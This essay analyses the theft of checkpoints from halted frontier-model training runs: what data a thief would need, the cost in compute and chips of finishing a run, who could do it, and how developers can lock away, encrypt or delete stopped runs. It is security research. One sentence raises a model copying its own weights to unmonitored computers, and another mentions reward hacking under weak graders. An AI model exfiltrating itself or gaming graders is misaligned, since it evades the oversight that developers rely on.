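Most pretraining data has public substitutes. Nvidia's sources for the 15-billion-weight model total about 8.5 trillion tokens, of which 86% came from web crawls and 7% from openly licensed code on GitHub. A thief could avoid most of the work of preparing such text by downloading a cleaned collection such as SlimPajama.

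A thief could find substitutes for mid-training data too. The Allen Institute for AI has published the Olmo 3 mixture, including the kind of mathematics and code that produced large gains late in training. A thief could also use an existing model to write more exercises, as the Olmo 3 team did.

Other data would be much harder to replace. Developers license archives from publishers and pay specialists to write problems, solutions and demonstrations. A thief might find pirated copies of licensed books and articles, but not material that specialists wrote for a single developer. The exact mixture of training data is also hard to reconstruct.

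How much quality would a thief lose by changing the data halfway? Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained a model with 10 billion weights on the Pile, continued with an equal amount of SlimPajama, and compared it with a model that had trained on both together:

| Training data | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both collections together, 600 billion tokens | 1.72 | 2.02 | 48.0 |
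| 300 billion from the Pile, then 300 billion, 95% from SlimPajama and 5% from the Pile | 1.79 | 2.00 | 47.7 |
| 300 billion from the Pile, then 300 billion from SlimPajama | 1.98 | 2.00 | 47.5 |

Mixing in 5% of the old data kept the average loss within 0.02 of the model trained on everything together. Without any old data, the model became noticeably worse at predicting text from the Pile, but its average benchmark score fell by only half a point. The one large exception was MMLU, where the model trained on both together scored 37.8%, while the other two scored 28.8% and 29.9%, not far above guessing. The team suspected that this was related to their limited amount of training data.

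This comparison probably overstates a thief's prospects, because the two collections are both public, come from similar sources, and partly overlap. If a frontier developer's private mixture is much better than any public one, switching to public data would put the thief at a greater disadvantage.

A thief without any of the original data could mix similar data into further training. Kotha and Liang did this with Llama 3 models of 8 billion weights, whose pretraining data Meta has not released. They mixed in SlimPajama while teaching one model Basque, which raised its accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. In another test, adding public instruction data improved a model's success at navigating websites by 4.5%.

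A thief may not want the exact original data mixture. When Parmar and colleagues trained their model on 300 billion more tokens of its original mixture, its average score across four benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 51.5, the smallest gain from any mixture they tried. Giving more weight to better sources and adding a small set of questions and answers raised the score to 55.4, and adjusting the learning rate and the timing of the switch between mixtures brought it to 56.1.

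The question-and-answer set had 2.8 billion tokens, or about 11 GB at 4 bytes per token, which is less than a thousandth of the size of a trillion-weight model's training state. Parmar and colleagues also used the set to pick out 60 billion tokens of similar documents from their pretraining data, and these raised the score of a longer run from 56.8 to 57.9. A developer's best selected data could therefore be worth much more to a thief than one would expect from its size, because it can also help the thief choose better public data.

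### RL tasks and graders

Public RL tasks can already improve a good model considerably. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 35,000 public mathematics problems, using each problem twice over about 270 RL steps. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 51% to about 78%. Some of this gain may have come from the model learning to finish within the test's limit of 3,000 tokens per answer.

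RL did much less for the team's own 1.2-billion-weight models, which were pretrained on far less data. One model's score rose from 4% to about 8%, and the other's from 8% to about 11%. Good tasks can't make up for a weak base model, so a thief with a strong base model and only public tasks is probably better off than one with a weak model and excellent tasks.

Mathematics is easy to train with RL because a program can check the final answer. To train an AI agent that works for hours, a developer has to build an environment with realistic software and data, and a grader that the model can't easily fool. Nvidia's published environments and grading model would give a thief a start, but poor graders would encourage reward hacking.

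Tasks and graders are valuable on their own, whereas an optimizer state is useless without its weights. Some tests for dangerous abilities need the same protection as tasks and graders, because a hacking test with automatic scoring can also be used as an RL task.

### How the answer depends on the stopping point

If a run stops partway through pretraining, the data selected for mid-training would be the most useful data to steal along with the weights, because a thief can more easily replace much of the remaining web text. The mid-training data would matter less if the developer had already put good material into pretraining, as seems to have happened with Olmo 3.

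RL tasks and graders are most valuable when a run stops after mid-training but before RL, because the model has not yet gained anything from RL. If the run stops halfway through a long RL phase, the tasks would usually add less, unless the developer had saved the hardest ones for last.

If pretraining never started, the data, tasks and records of experiments could save a rival developer months of work, but the rival would still have to pay for the entire training run.

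## What would it cost to finish a stolen checkpoint, and who could do it?

A thief who wants the finished model has to finish the training. The cost depends on how far the run had got and how much of the work comes after pretraining. Post-training used to be almost free but can now cost more than pretraining, so a pretraining checkpoint accounts for a smaller share of the total training cost than it did in 2024.

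### How much of the work remains

In computing alone, the finishing cost is what remains of pretraining plus what remains of post-training. Mid-training is usually short enough to count as part of pretraining here. Let pretraining cost 1 and post-training cost p. If a run stops after a share s of pretraining, finishing it takes this fraction of the whole:

(1 − s + p) / (1 + p)

If the run stops after a share t of post-training, the fraction is (1 − t)p / (1 + p). The table gives the result for three values of p. The largest, 5.7, means post-training takes 85% of all computing.

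| Where the run stopped | Left to do if p = 0.1 | If p = 1 | If p = 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the way through pretraining | 0.3 of 1.1 (27%) | 1.2 of 2 (60%) | 5.9 of 6.7 (88%) |
| End of pretraining | 0.1 of 1.1 (9%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 5.7 of 6.7 (85%) |
| Halfway through post-training | 0.05 of 1.1 (5%) | 0.5 of 2 (25%) | 2.85 of 6.7 (43%) |

A checkpoint from 80% of the way through pretraining saves the thief 0.8 units of work whatever p is, but that is 73% of the run when p is 0.1 and only 40% when p is 1. A checkpoint from halfway through post-training saves 1.05 units when p is 0.1 and 1.5 when p is 1. So as RL grows, a pretraining checkpoint saves a smaller share of the total work, while a post-training checkpoint saves more units of work.

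These figures assume that the thief wants the model the developer had planned. A thief who settles for a weaker model can pay less. The second half of a long RL run may add only about a sixth of the total gain, so a thief might skip it. A short learning-rate decay could also replace the last part of pretraining, though the model would probably perform worse after RL. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, which describes a coding model from the software company Cursor, reports that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL.

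A thief could also skip some RL and let the model work longer on each task. An essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, argues that this is often more efficient for tasks the model can already solve with enough computing. But it adds that RL can also enable the model to do tasks that it couldn't do with any amount of extra running time.

### How large is RL's share?

DeepSeek's V3 model shows how cheap post-training was at the end of 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer documents and 5,000 for post-training. At the report's price of $2 per GPU-hour, post-training cost $10,000 out of about $5.6 million, or 0.2%. The true share was higher, because these figures leave out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that V3 learned from during post-training.

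Xiaomi's RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $2.6 million. By a common rule, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, so pretraining with 42 billion weights in use and 30 trillion tokens would take about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's top speed and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The midpoints of these ranges give a pretraining cost of about $19 million, so RL would have cost about 14% as much as pretraining. The ends of the ranges give 6 to 29%.

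Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that the company scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more computing than pretraining the base model had. For the later Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) reports an outside estimate that Cursor's own work accounted for about 85% of the total computing, which is the source of the 5.7 in the table. That estimate is second-hand, and Cursor is an unusual case because it started from another company's model and had good reason to spend its money on the later stages.

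Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the split between pretraining and RL for their best models. There is better evidence that RL can add a lot to a given base model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses and pointed out that they do not depend on the RL stage. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining loss. Neither comparison includes the cost of the RL.

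Theory doesn't settle whether RL's share will keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a joint formula for both stages to experiments on very small models and concluded that RL should get a proportionally larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) analyzed a much simpler learner mathematically and found that pretraining should always get the largest share, and that RL's best share first rises with the budget and then falls. Neither studied anything close to a frontier run. For a large model today, a p between 0.1 and 1 seems a reasonable guess, with higher values possible for a developer that concentrates on RL.

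Policy could also raise the share. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could encourage developers to intensify RL. If they did, stolen base models would need more work to finish, and checkpoints from late in RL would become more valuable.

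### What it costs in money

Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed this in December, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes post-training.

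Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, 10²⁶ operations of pretraining would cost about $250 million, or from $120 million to $560 million across the range of those assumptions. RL costs more per operation because much of it consists of running the model, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu's main text assumes that RL runs chips at 5 to 20% of their top speed, while their appendix assumes only 1 to 10%. At the middle of the higher range, RL costs twice as much as pretraining for the same number of operations.

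Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations, half in pretraining and half in post-training. The whole run costs about $380 million. Finishing it from 80% of the way through pretraining costs about $280 million, which is 73% of the total instead of the 60% in the table. Finishing it from halfway through post-training costs about $125 million. These estimates are for older chips, and newer chips should be cheaper per operation.

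That is a small sum for a leading developer but a large one for almost anyone else. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the entire run would equal about three and a half days of that spending. Denain and Wu found that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million in a year on computing for research and development, and its competitor Z.ai spent $216 million.

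The final run is also the smaller part of a developer's costs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of its released models accounted for roughly 10% of that. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A checkpoint reflects much of what the developer learned from this work, and the thief gets it without paying for the failures. But a pretraining checkpoint doesn't include what the developer learned about RL, so the thief would have to repeat some of that research or steal the developer's records too.

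### How fewer chips stretch the time

Having the money to finish a stolen checkpoint does not help much if the thief can't buy the chips. US export controls restrict China's access to the best ones. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing capacity as Nvidia.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the electric power available to four buildings at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and sales records to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were operating there, equivalent to roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

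Ten days of work at Colossus 2 would therefore take about 143 days at Horinger (10 ÷ 0.07). Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the work could take from about 80 to 315 days.

But a thief may need less computing than ten days of Colossus 2 would provide. At 25% of top speed, the site would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, more than twice what most of the 2026 Claude models took in total. Under the same assumptions as for the costs, Horinger could finish the example model in about 64 days from a checkpoint saved 80% of the way through pretraining, or in 29 days from one saved halfway through post-training. backslashN drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

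The models that matter here are probably among the exceptions to "most." In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the pretraining run Anthropic delayed to January might use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Horinger would need almost two and a half years to complete a run of that size. The last fifth alone would take nearly six months, before any post-training. These guesses suggest that a chip shortage would slow a thief much more with the next generation of models than with most of this year's.

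RL can start on far fewer chips. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports RL on DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, with 512 chips of the kind Huawei makes, less than half a percent of the number at Horinger. Each step took about 50 minutes, so 1,000 steps would take about 35 days. The steps were probably much smaller than Xiaomi's, which covered about 25,000 attempts each. The result therefore shows that a modest cluster can continue RL on a large model, but it doesn't show that such a cluster can match a frontier run.

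### Unfamiliar code and chips

A thief also has to get the training to work. Even if the thief has the developer's code, it may depend on internal tools and a particular type of chip. Without the code, engineers would have to reconstruct the model's design from the names and sizes of the blocks of weights in the checkpoint, because frontier developers don't publish their designs. Small mistakes could leave them with a model that runs but performs badly.

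Ant Group's experience suggests that changing chips is hard. The company trained its 290-billion-weight Ling-Plus model on five hardware configurations. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that some basic operations, including those that send each token to the right part of the model, were missing on some chips or gave inconsistent results. Small rounding differences accumulated over a long run until the outcomes clearly diverged. The team also had to handle sudden jumps in the loss. Only two of the five chip types supported 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer's low-precision training code might not run at all on the other three.

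Ant nevertheless succeeded, and saved about 20% of the cost of pretraining by using the less powerful chips. But its engineers had their own code, knew the model, and could compare results between systems at every stage. A thief with only a checkpoint would have much less to compare against. A capable team could probably solve these problems in weeks or months, in addition to the computing time, but few groups have such a team.

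### Reasons to steal weights

Even a thief who could finish a model may not want to. Banerjee gives two reasons in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list that he says he wrote hastily. A thief probably couldn't profit by selling access to the model, because the developer has more chips and lower costs per customer and could respond by releasing its own best model. A thief could also learn the model's architecture from the weights, but little about how to train the next model, unless the developer trained the stolen one on its own internal documents.

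A reader replied that developers probably keep such secrets out of the training data, but that the format of the saved weights might reveal more about the design than Banerjee suggests. Banerjee's second doubt is weaker for a halted run than for a finished model, because the code, logs and data mixture may be stored near the checkpoint. He himself thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably also stolen many of the developer's technical secrets.

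On the other side, Banerjee lists several motives:

- Removing the safety training and using the model for surveillance, weapons development or other misuse.
- Selling it to a state, perhaps for more than $100 million, though he doubts that it would be worth so much.
- Getting a model that is not yet public, especially one that speeds up AI research.
- Publishing it for ideological reasons.

He adds that the thief might be the model itself, copying its weights to computers where nobody monitors it.

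Access to an unreleased model seems the strongest motive for stealing from a halted run, since the model may never become public otherwise. Banerjee gives the example of a future model that makes AI research five times faster, which a lagging country could use to catch up. A checkpoint from late in RL might already be good enough for that, but a thief who took one from the middle of pretraining would first have to pay for the rest of the training.

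### Who could finish it

**A state with a national laboratory** has the best combination of means and motive. It can pay for the training, assign engineers for months and use the result in secret, so it doesn't need customers. China could also draw on more than one site. By March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, which together equal roughly 690,000 H100s, or about 60% of Colossus 2. Most of these chips are presumably in use for other work, and pretraining across distant sites is difficult. RL is easier to spread out because separate groups of chips can attempt tasks independently. A state with few AI chips, such as Russia in Banerjee's example, could run a finished model but would struggle to complete an early checkpoint.

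The rival companies most able to finish a stolen checkpoint need it least. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which in principle could do Horinger's 64 days of work in about three. But a company of that size has strong models of its own, and would risk lawsuits and prosecution for a small gain. Many employees would have to know about the theft, or would at least wonder where the new model came from. Banerjee also points out that a developer can train a secret trigger phrase into its models to recognise a stolen copy offered to the public. A smaller company would gain more from a stolen checkpoint but has less money to finish it. Finishing the early checkpoint in the example would cost $280 million, twice what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. Finishing the late one would cost $125 million, nearly 90% of MiniMax's spending that year.

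Criminals are very unlikely to be able to finish a frontier pretraining run, but running a model is much cheaper. A trillion 8-bit weights take up 1 TB, which fits in the memory of two servers with eight 80 GB chips each. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the two servers cost less than $900 a day. A criminal group could therefore use a checkpoint from late in RL, while one from the middle of pretraining would mostly be something to sell. The buyer could be a state able to finish the training, so a thief's lack of chips is only limited reassurance.

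An insider who publishes the files needs no chips, because any group with some means could then download them and try to finish the model. These groups could also share improvements and try to remove whatever safety training the model had. Banerjee thinks states are very unlikely to publish a stolen model, since doing so would harm them diplomatically. It would also give away their advantage. The cost of finishing the model protects the developer least after a leak, because the model could be finished by the best-equipped person in the world who is willing to use the files, even if the person who took them couldn't do it.

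### Alternatives to theft

A thief could start from a free model instead of a stolen one. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Its successor, Composer 2.5, uses the same base and ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If most of the cost is in post-training, stealing a pretraining checkpoint gains the thief only whatever quality it has beyond the best open model, and the thief still has to pay for post-training. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. That would apply to thieves as well as to open developers.

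The difference in quality may still matter a lot if it includes a dangerous ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Banerjee argues that frontier weights aren't worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind. They are worth more if the gap is six or seven months, and even more if the stolen model is ahead of anything its developer has released.

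Learning from a rival's outputs is another low-cost way to develop a model. MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, according to an Anthropic disclosure cited by Denain and Wu. Denain and Wu expected companies that learn from the frontier to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, which fits that expectation. But Z.ai's share was 12.3%, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, so it is unclear how much followers save. A rival also can't collect outputs from a halted model that the developer never released.

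This route is also getting harder. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) describes simultaneous US moves in November 2026 to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and training on American models' outputs. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. These measures make a stolen checkpoint more attractive by closing off the legal and semi-legal alternatives, but the limits on chips also make it harder to finish.

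Training a model from scratch costs more than finishing any checkpoint, but it leaves the developer with staff who know how to do it again. That may be worth the extra money to a state or company that plans to keep developing frontier models. A stolen checkpoint makes most sense for someone who wants one particular ability soon, or who could use a strong model to speed up their own research.

### How fast a checkpoint loses value

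机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published curves include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. It says the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A thief who took the August model would have had a better model than any available to the public, but Anthropic had moved on to newer models within three months.

The time needed to finish a checkpoint uses up part of the thief's lead over open models. If open models take six to seven months to match a finished model, a thief who needs 143 days to finish the checkpoint has one or two months left before an equally capable model is free to download. A thief who needs 64 days has four or five. An unreleased model starts further ahead, which would add some months to the lead, but engineering problems would shorten it.

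Progress also makes it cheaper to finish an old checkpoint. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and according to its essay on running costs, RL has likely become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. A thief could keep a base model that is too expensive to finish today and finish it next year with better methods. By then it would probably be mediocre by frontier standards, but it would be more capable than the developer's tests showed when the run stopped.

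For misuse, a model's rank matters less than what it can do. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model exists. Hacking ability loses some of its value as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws, but many organisations are slow to install the fixes. The comparison also assumes that the field keeps advancing. If the leading developers all stopped at about the same time, nobody would overtake the stolen checkpoint, and even a thief with few chips would have time to finish it.

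## Can a stopped run be locked away or deleted?

A developer can protect a stopped run much better than a running one, as long as nobody needs to use the model. But developers often pause a run to study the model, which brings back many of the opportunities for theft. Deletion gives more protection, but it is expensive, hard to do completely and almost impossible to prove to outsiders. Most existing rules barely address what should happen to an unfinished model after a stop.

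### What changes when training stops

An unauthorized copy of the model is hard to spot during training because so much legitimate copying is going on. Thousands of machines hold parts of the model in memory and save copies to storage all day. A run that saves a 14 TB training state every 33 minutes writes about 600 TB a day. Engineers also replace broken machines, change the code and copy checkpoints to other clusters for testing.

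After a stop, the developer can move the checkpoints to a few storage devices, encrypt them, disconnect the devices from every network and lock them in a room. Nobody then has a routine reason to read a checkpoint, so any attempt deserves an investigation.

If the developer encrypts the checkpoints, it mainly has to protect a key of about 32 bytes, which it can divide among several people. To make a key that needs two people, the developer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the height of the key, and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point reveals nothing because it is consistent with every possible key. To require more people, the developer uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

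If five people hold shares of the key and any three can recover it, a thief has to rob, bribe or deceive three of them. The developer can lose two shares and still open the files. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share, independently of the others, the chance of losing the model is about 0.1%.

Encryption only protects a model that nobody is running, because chips normally need the decrypted weights in memory. Confidential computing reduces this problem by using hardware that shields data even while a program works on it and releases the key only to approved software. In its report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) found overwhelming agreement among the experts it consulted that confidential computing was an important next step, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

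OpenAI's August pause shows how quickly a stopped model comes back into use. As the company moved its workloads into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. That makes sense, since a pause achieves little if nobody learns from it, but it meant that safety researchers were among the first to need working copies of the weights again.

A developer could compromise by keeping one copy of the weights for research and locking everything else away. This would leave fewer copies to defend, but the remaining one would be the most valuable, since a thief can use the weights without the optimizer state. Researchers could do some of their work on an earlier, weaker checkpoint, but they would have to run the newest one to find out whether it is dangerous.

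### Risks that grow during a stop

The longer a model exists, the more chances attackers have to steal it. If an attacker has a 1% chance of success each month, the chance of theft is about 1.5% over a six-week pause, 11% over a year and 45% over five years. The risk also accumulates for models in ordinary use, but developers replace them regularly, and a thief usually wants the latest one. A stopped model could stay attractive for years if it had an unusual ability, especially if other developers had stopped too.

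A stored checkpoint's protection may also weaken over time. The people who designed the safeguards leave, the software becomes outdated, and managers may be tempted to spend less on guarding something that earns nothing. An encrypted copy stolen today is useless without the key, but becomes dangerous if the key leaks in three years.

When a developer announces a stop, potential thieves learn that there is something worth stealing. OpenAI published its August warning about Astra's hacking ability, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after reaching its conclusion. The company had good reason to warn the people who defend computer systems, but foreign intelligence agencies also learned which model to look for before it had finished improving its security.

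A stop might also turn some employees into a threat. People who have spent months on a model may resent seeing it shelved, some may think the public should have it, and others may leave for a competitor. This is a guess, since no employee is known to have stolen a model because of a pause, but RAND's experts generally considered insiders a significant risk even without a pause.

Insiders' access is easier to limit after a stop. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless developers drastically cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. Much of the harm from such a cut is lost productivity, and little is lost if nobody is working on the run. A developer could withdraw nearly everyone's access on the day the run stops.

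A developer can lock up the checkpoints from a stopped run, but it can't take back what its employees know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a developer generally can't isolate its training methods as a single file, because they are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. Locking up the checkpoints therefore protects the training methods much less than it protects the model.

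### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the usual reference for how well a developer protects its weights. The team interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each of them. It then defined five security levels by the strongest attackers a system can probably withstand, with example measures for each:

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures for weights |
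|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and logs; encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; tracking of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through restricted software; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
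| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from networks; supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because RAND assumes a state may know of many unpublished flaws and get through several layers.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore much less certain to work than their definitions suggest.

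Outside estimates put the leading developers at or below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter post, rates their security as broadly equivalent to SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most were completing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on SL4. The speaker added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would violate even SL2. Companies do not publish their levels, so these are informed guesses. Both estimates imply that a capable state could probably steal a leading developer's weights if it tried hard enough.

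RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. One of the main obstacles is that customers need internet access to a model that is in use. RAND makes an exception for production models in its SL5 measures and calls for more research on how to protect them. A stopped model has no customers, so its developer could isolate it completely and avoid that obstacle.

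The other requirements would remain, including trustworthy hardware, vetted suppliers, guards and protection of key staff. Secure buildings and special hardware take years to plan. A developer that started preparing only after finding a dangerous ability would probably have to store the model in whatever facility it already had.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights take up far more space than most secrets, which gives the defender an advantage. If the only connection out of the storage area carries 1 MB per second, an intruder needs about 23 days to copy out 2 TB of weights and about 162 days to copy out a 14 TB training state. An 8-bit version of the weights, at 1 TB, still takes more than 11 days. Hardware can enforce the limit, so an intruder who controls the software can't simply raise it.

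RAND includes such limits at SL4 but describes a heated debate about them. Some experts considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely restrict legitimate use.

Limiting how fast data can leave the servers could protect the weights well during a pause, even though it is useless for a busy service. A public service that sends out 10 million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, needs 40 MB per second, and at that rate 2 TB of weights can leave in 14 hours. Researchers testing a stopped model could manage with much less. A connection of 10 KB per second carries about 2,500 tokens per second, and the weights would take more than six years to pass through it.

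A limit on transfer speed mainly gives the developer time to notice a theft and react. In September, OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop a run after its automatic shutdown had failed. At 1 MB per second, a thief could have copied only 9 GB in that time, less than half a percent of the weights. But if nobody notices, a thief could copy 3.6 TB at the same speed during a six-week pause, which is more than the full weights.

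The limit doesn't help against someone who carries a storage device out of the building, and it does little to protect small secrets. A description of the training method would pass through in less than a second.

### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week they were circulating online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model Mistral had shared for early use. Both models were ready for others to use, and their weights leaked after the companies had given them to outsiders, rather than through a break-in at the developer.

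As far as is publicly known, other incidents did not involve copying weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about the company's technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group could use the model, which is different from having its weights.

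As of December 2026, no theft of an unfinished frontier model is publicly known. This may be partly because developers rarely share such models, so outsiders have fewer chances to leak one. That could change as companies give outside evaluators more access to their systems, which Anthropic has begun to do.

But the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because people shared the files openly. A state that stole an unfinished model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out.

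### What deletion costs and what it misses

Deleting a model would prevent later theft, but the developer would lose what it had paid for. In the earlier example of a $380 million run, a checkpoint from 80% of the way through pretraining took about $100 million of computing, and one from halfway through post-training took about $255 million. The developer would also lose the chance to study how the model came to behave as it did. After an incident, investigators or courts might want the developer to keep the model as evidence.

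A developer that finds a dangerous ability during RL could delete only the latest checkpoints, go back to the pretrained model, and keep most of its investment. This would remove the danger only if RL created the ability rather than making an existing one easier to use, and researchers have not settled which it does.

Deletion also doesn't stop the developer from making the model again. If the developer keeps the data and the code, it can repeat the run for roughly the same price, and probably for less in later years. Deletion therefore protects against thieves, but only partly against current or new managers deciding to rebuild the model.

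Deleting a stopped run is hard because the developer has to find every copy. It may have kept hundreds of older checkpoints and backups at other sites. Research teams may have their own copies, including smaller 8-bit versions, merged checkpoints and models trained further for experiments. Temporary files can remain on the disks of machines that ran tests. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as one way thieves get around a company's main defences, and considers storing copies on a small number of controlled systems a precondition for many other protections.

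Some of what the model learned may also survive in other models. Deleting every copy of Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, would not have removed what Maverick had already learned from it.

### Destroying the key instead of the files

An ordinary delete command usually only marks a file's space as free, and the contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them. Overwriting a single 14 TB checkpoint at 1 GB per second takes almost four hours. Solid-state drives also move data around internally, so an overwrite can miss fragments of the old file.

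A developer can encrypt each checkpoint before writing it to disk and keep the key in a separate secure device. Destroying the key later makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups and copies a thief has already taken. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can find it by trying them all. If the developer has split the key so that any three of five people can recover it, destroying three shares is enough.

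Deleting a checkpoint by destroying its encryption key works only if the developer planned for it. It doesn't affect unencrypted copies, such as one on a researcher's laptop, and it fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key. Companies normally back up important keys because losing one can destroy years of work, but every backup makes deletion less certain. RAND's SL5 measures include an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out alternative ways to retrieve a key. A developer that adopted this policy would risk losing a valuable model by accident.

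### Can outsiders verify that a model is gone?

An outside inspector can confirm that a developer has destroyed particular files or a particular key. A secure device can produce a signed record when it erases a key. For files, the inspector can have a storage system fill its whole capacity with random data and then check that the data is there. If it is, the system has no room left for the old model.

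Neither test can rule out a copy somewhere else. The inspector would need a complete record of where the weights had been since training began, and would have to trust that the developer hadn't made an unrecorded copy. Outsiders who had been present from the start could provide better evidence than ones who arrived for the deletion. Interviews and whistleblower protection would also help, but even together, these measures would only make a hidden copy less likely.

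Chips are easier to check because they are physical objects that nobody can duplicate quickly. This difference matters for treaties, as the draft agreement discussed below shows.

### What the companies' own frameworks require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve company policies, lists model weight security among the components they share. Anthropic's earlier policy was unusually direct about what should happen if that security was inadequate.

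Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from 2023, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. Version 2.2, from May 2025, was more detailed. If a model needed a stricter level of protection, called ASL-3, and Anthropic couldn't provide it immediately, three provisions applied to the weights:

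- Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Its example was storing the weights in a "single-purpose, isolated network".
- If such measures were not enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected that this would rarely be necessary.
- Anthropic would compare any model in pretraining with the one that needed ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause its training until the required security was in place.

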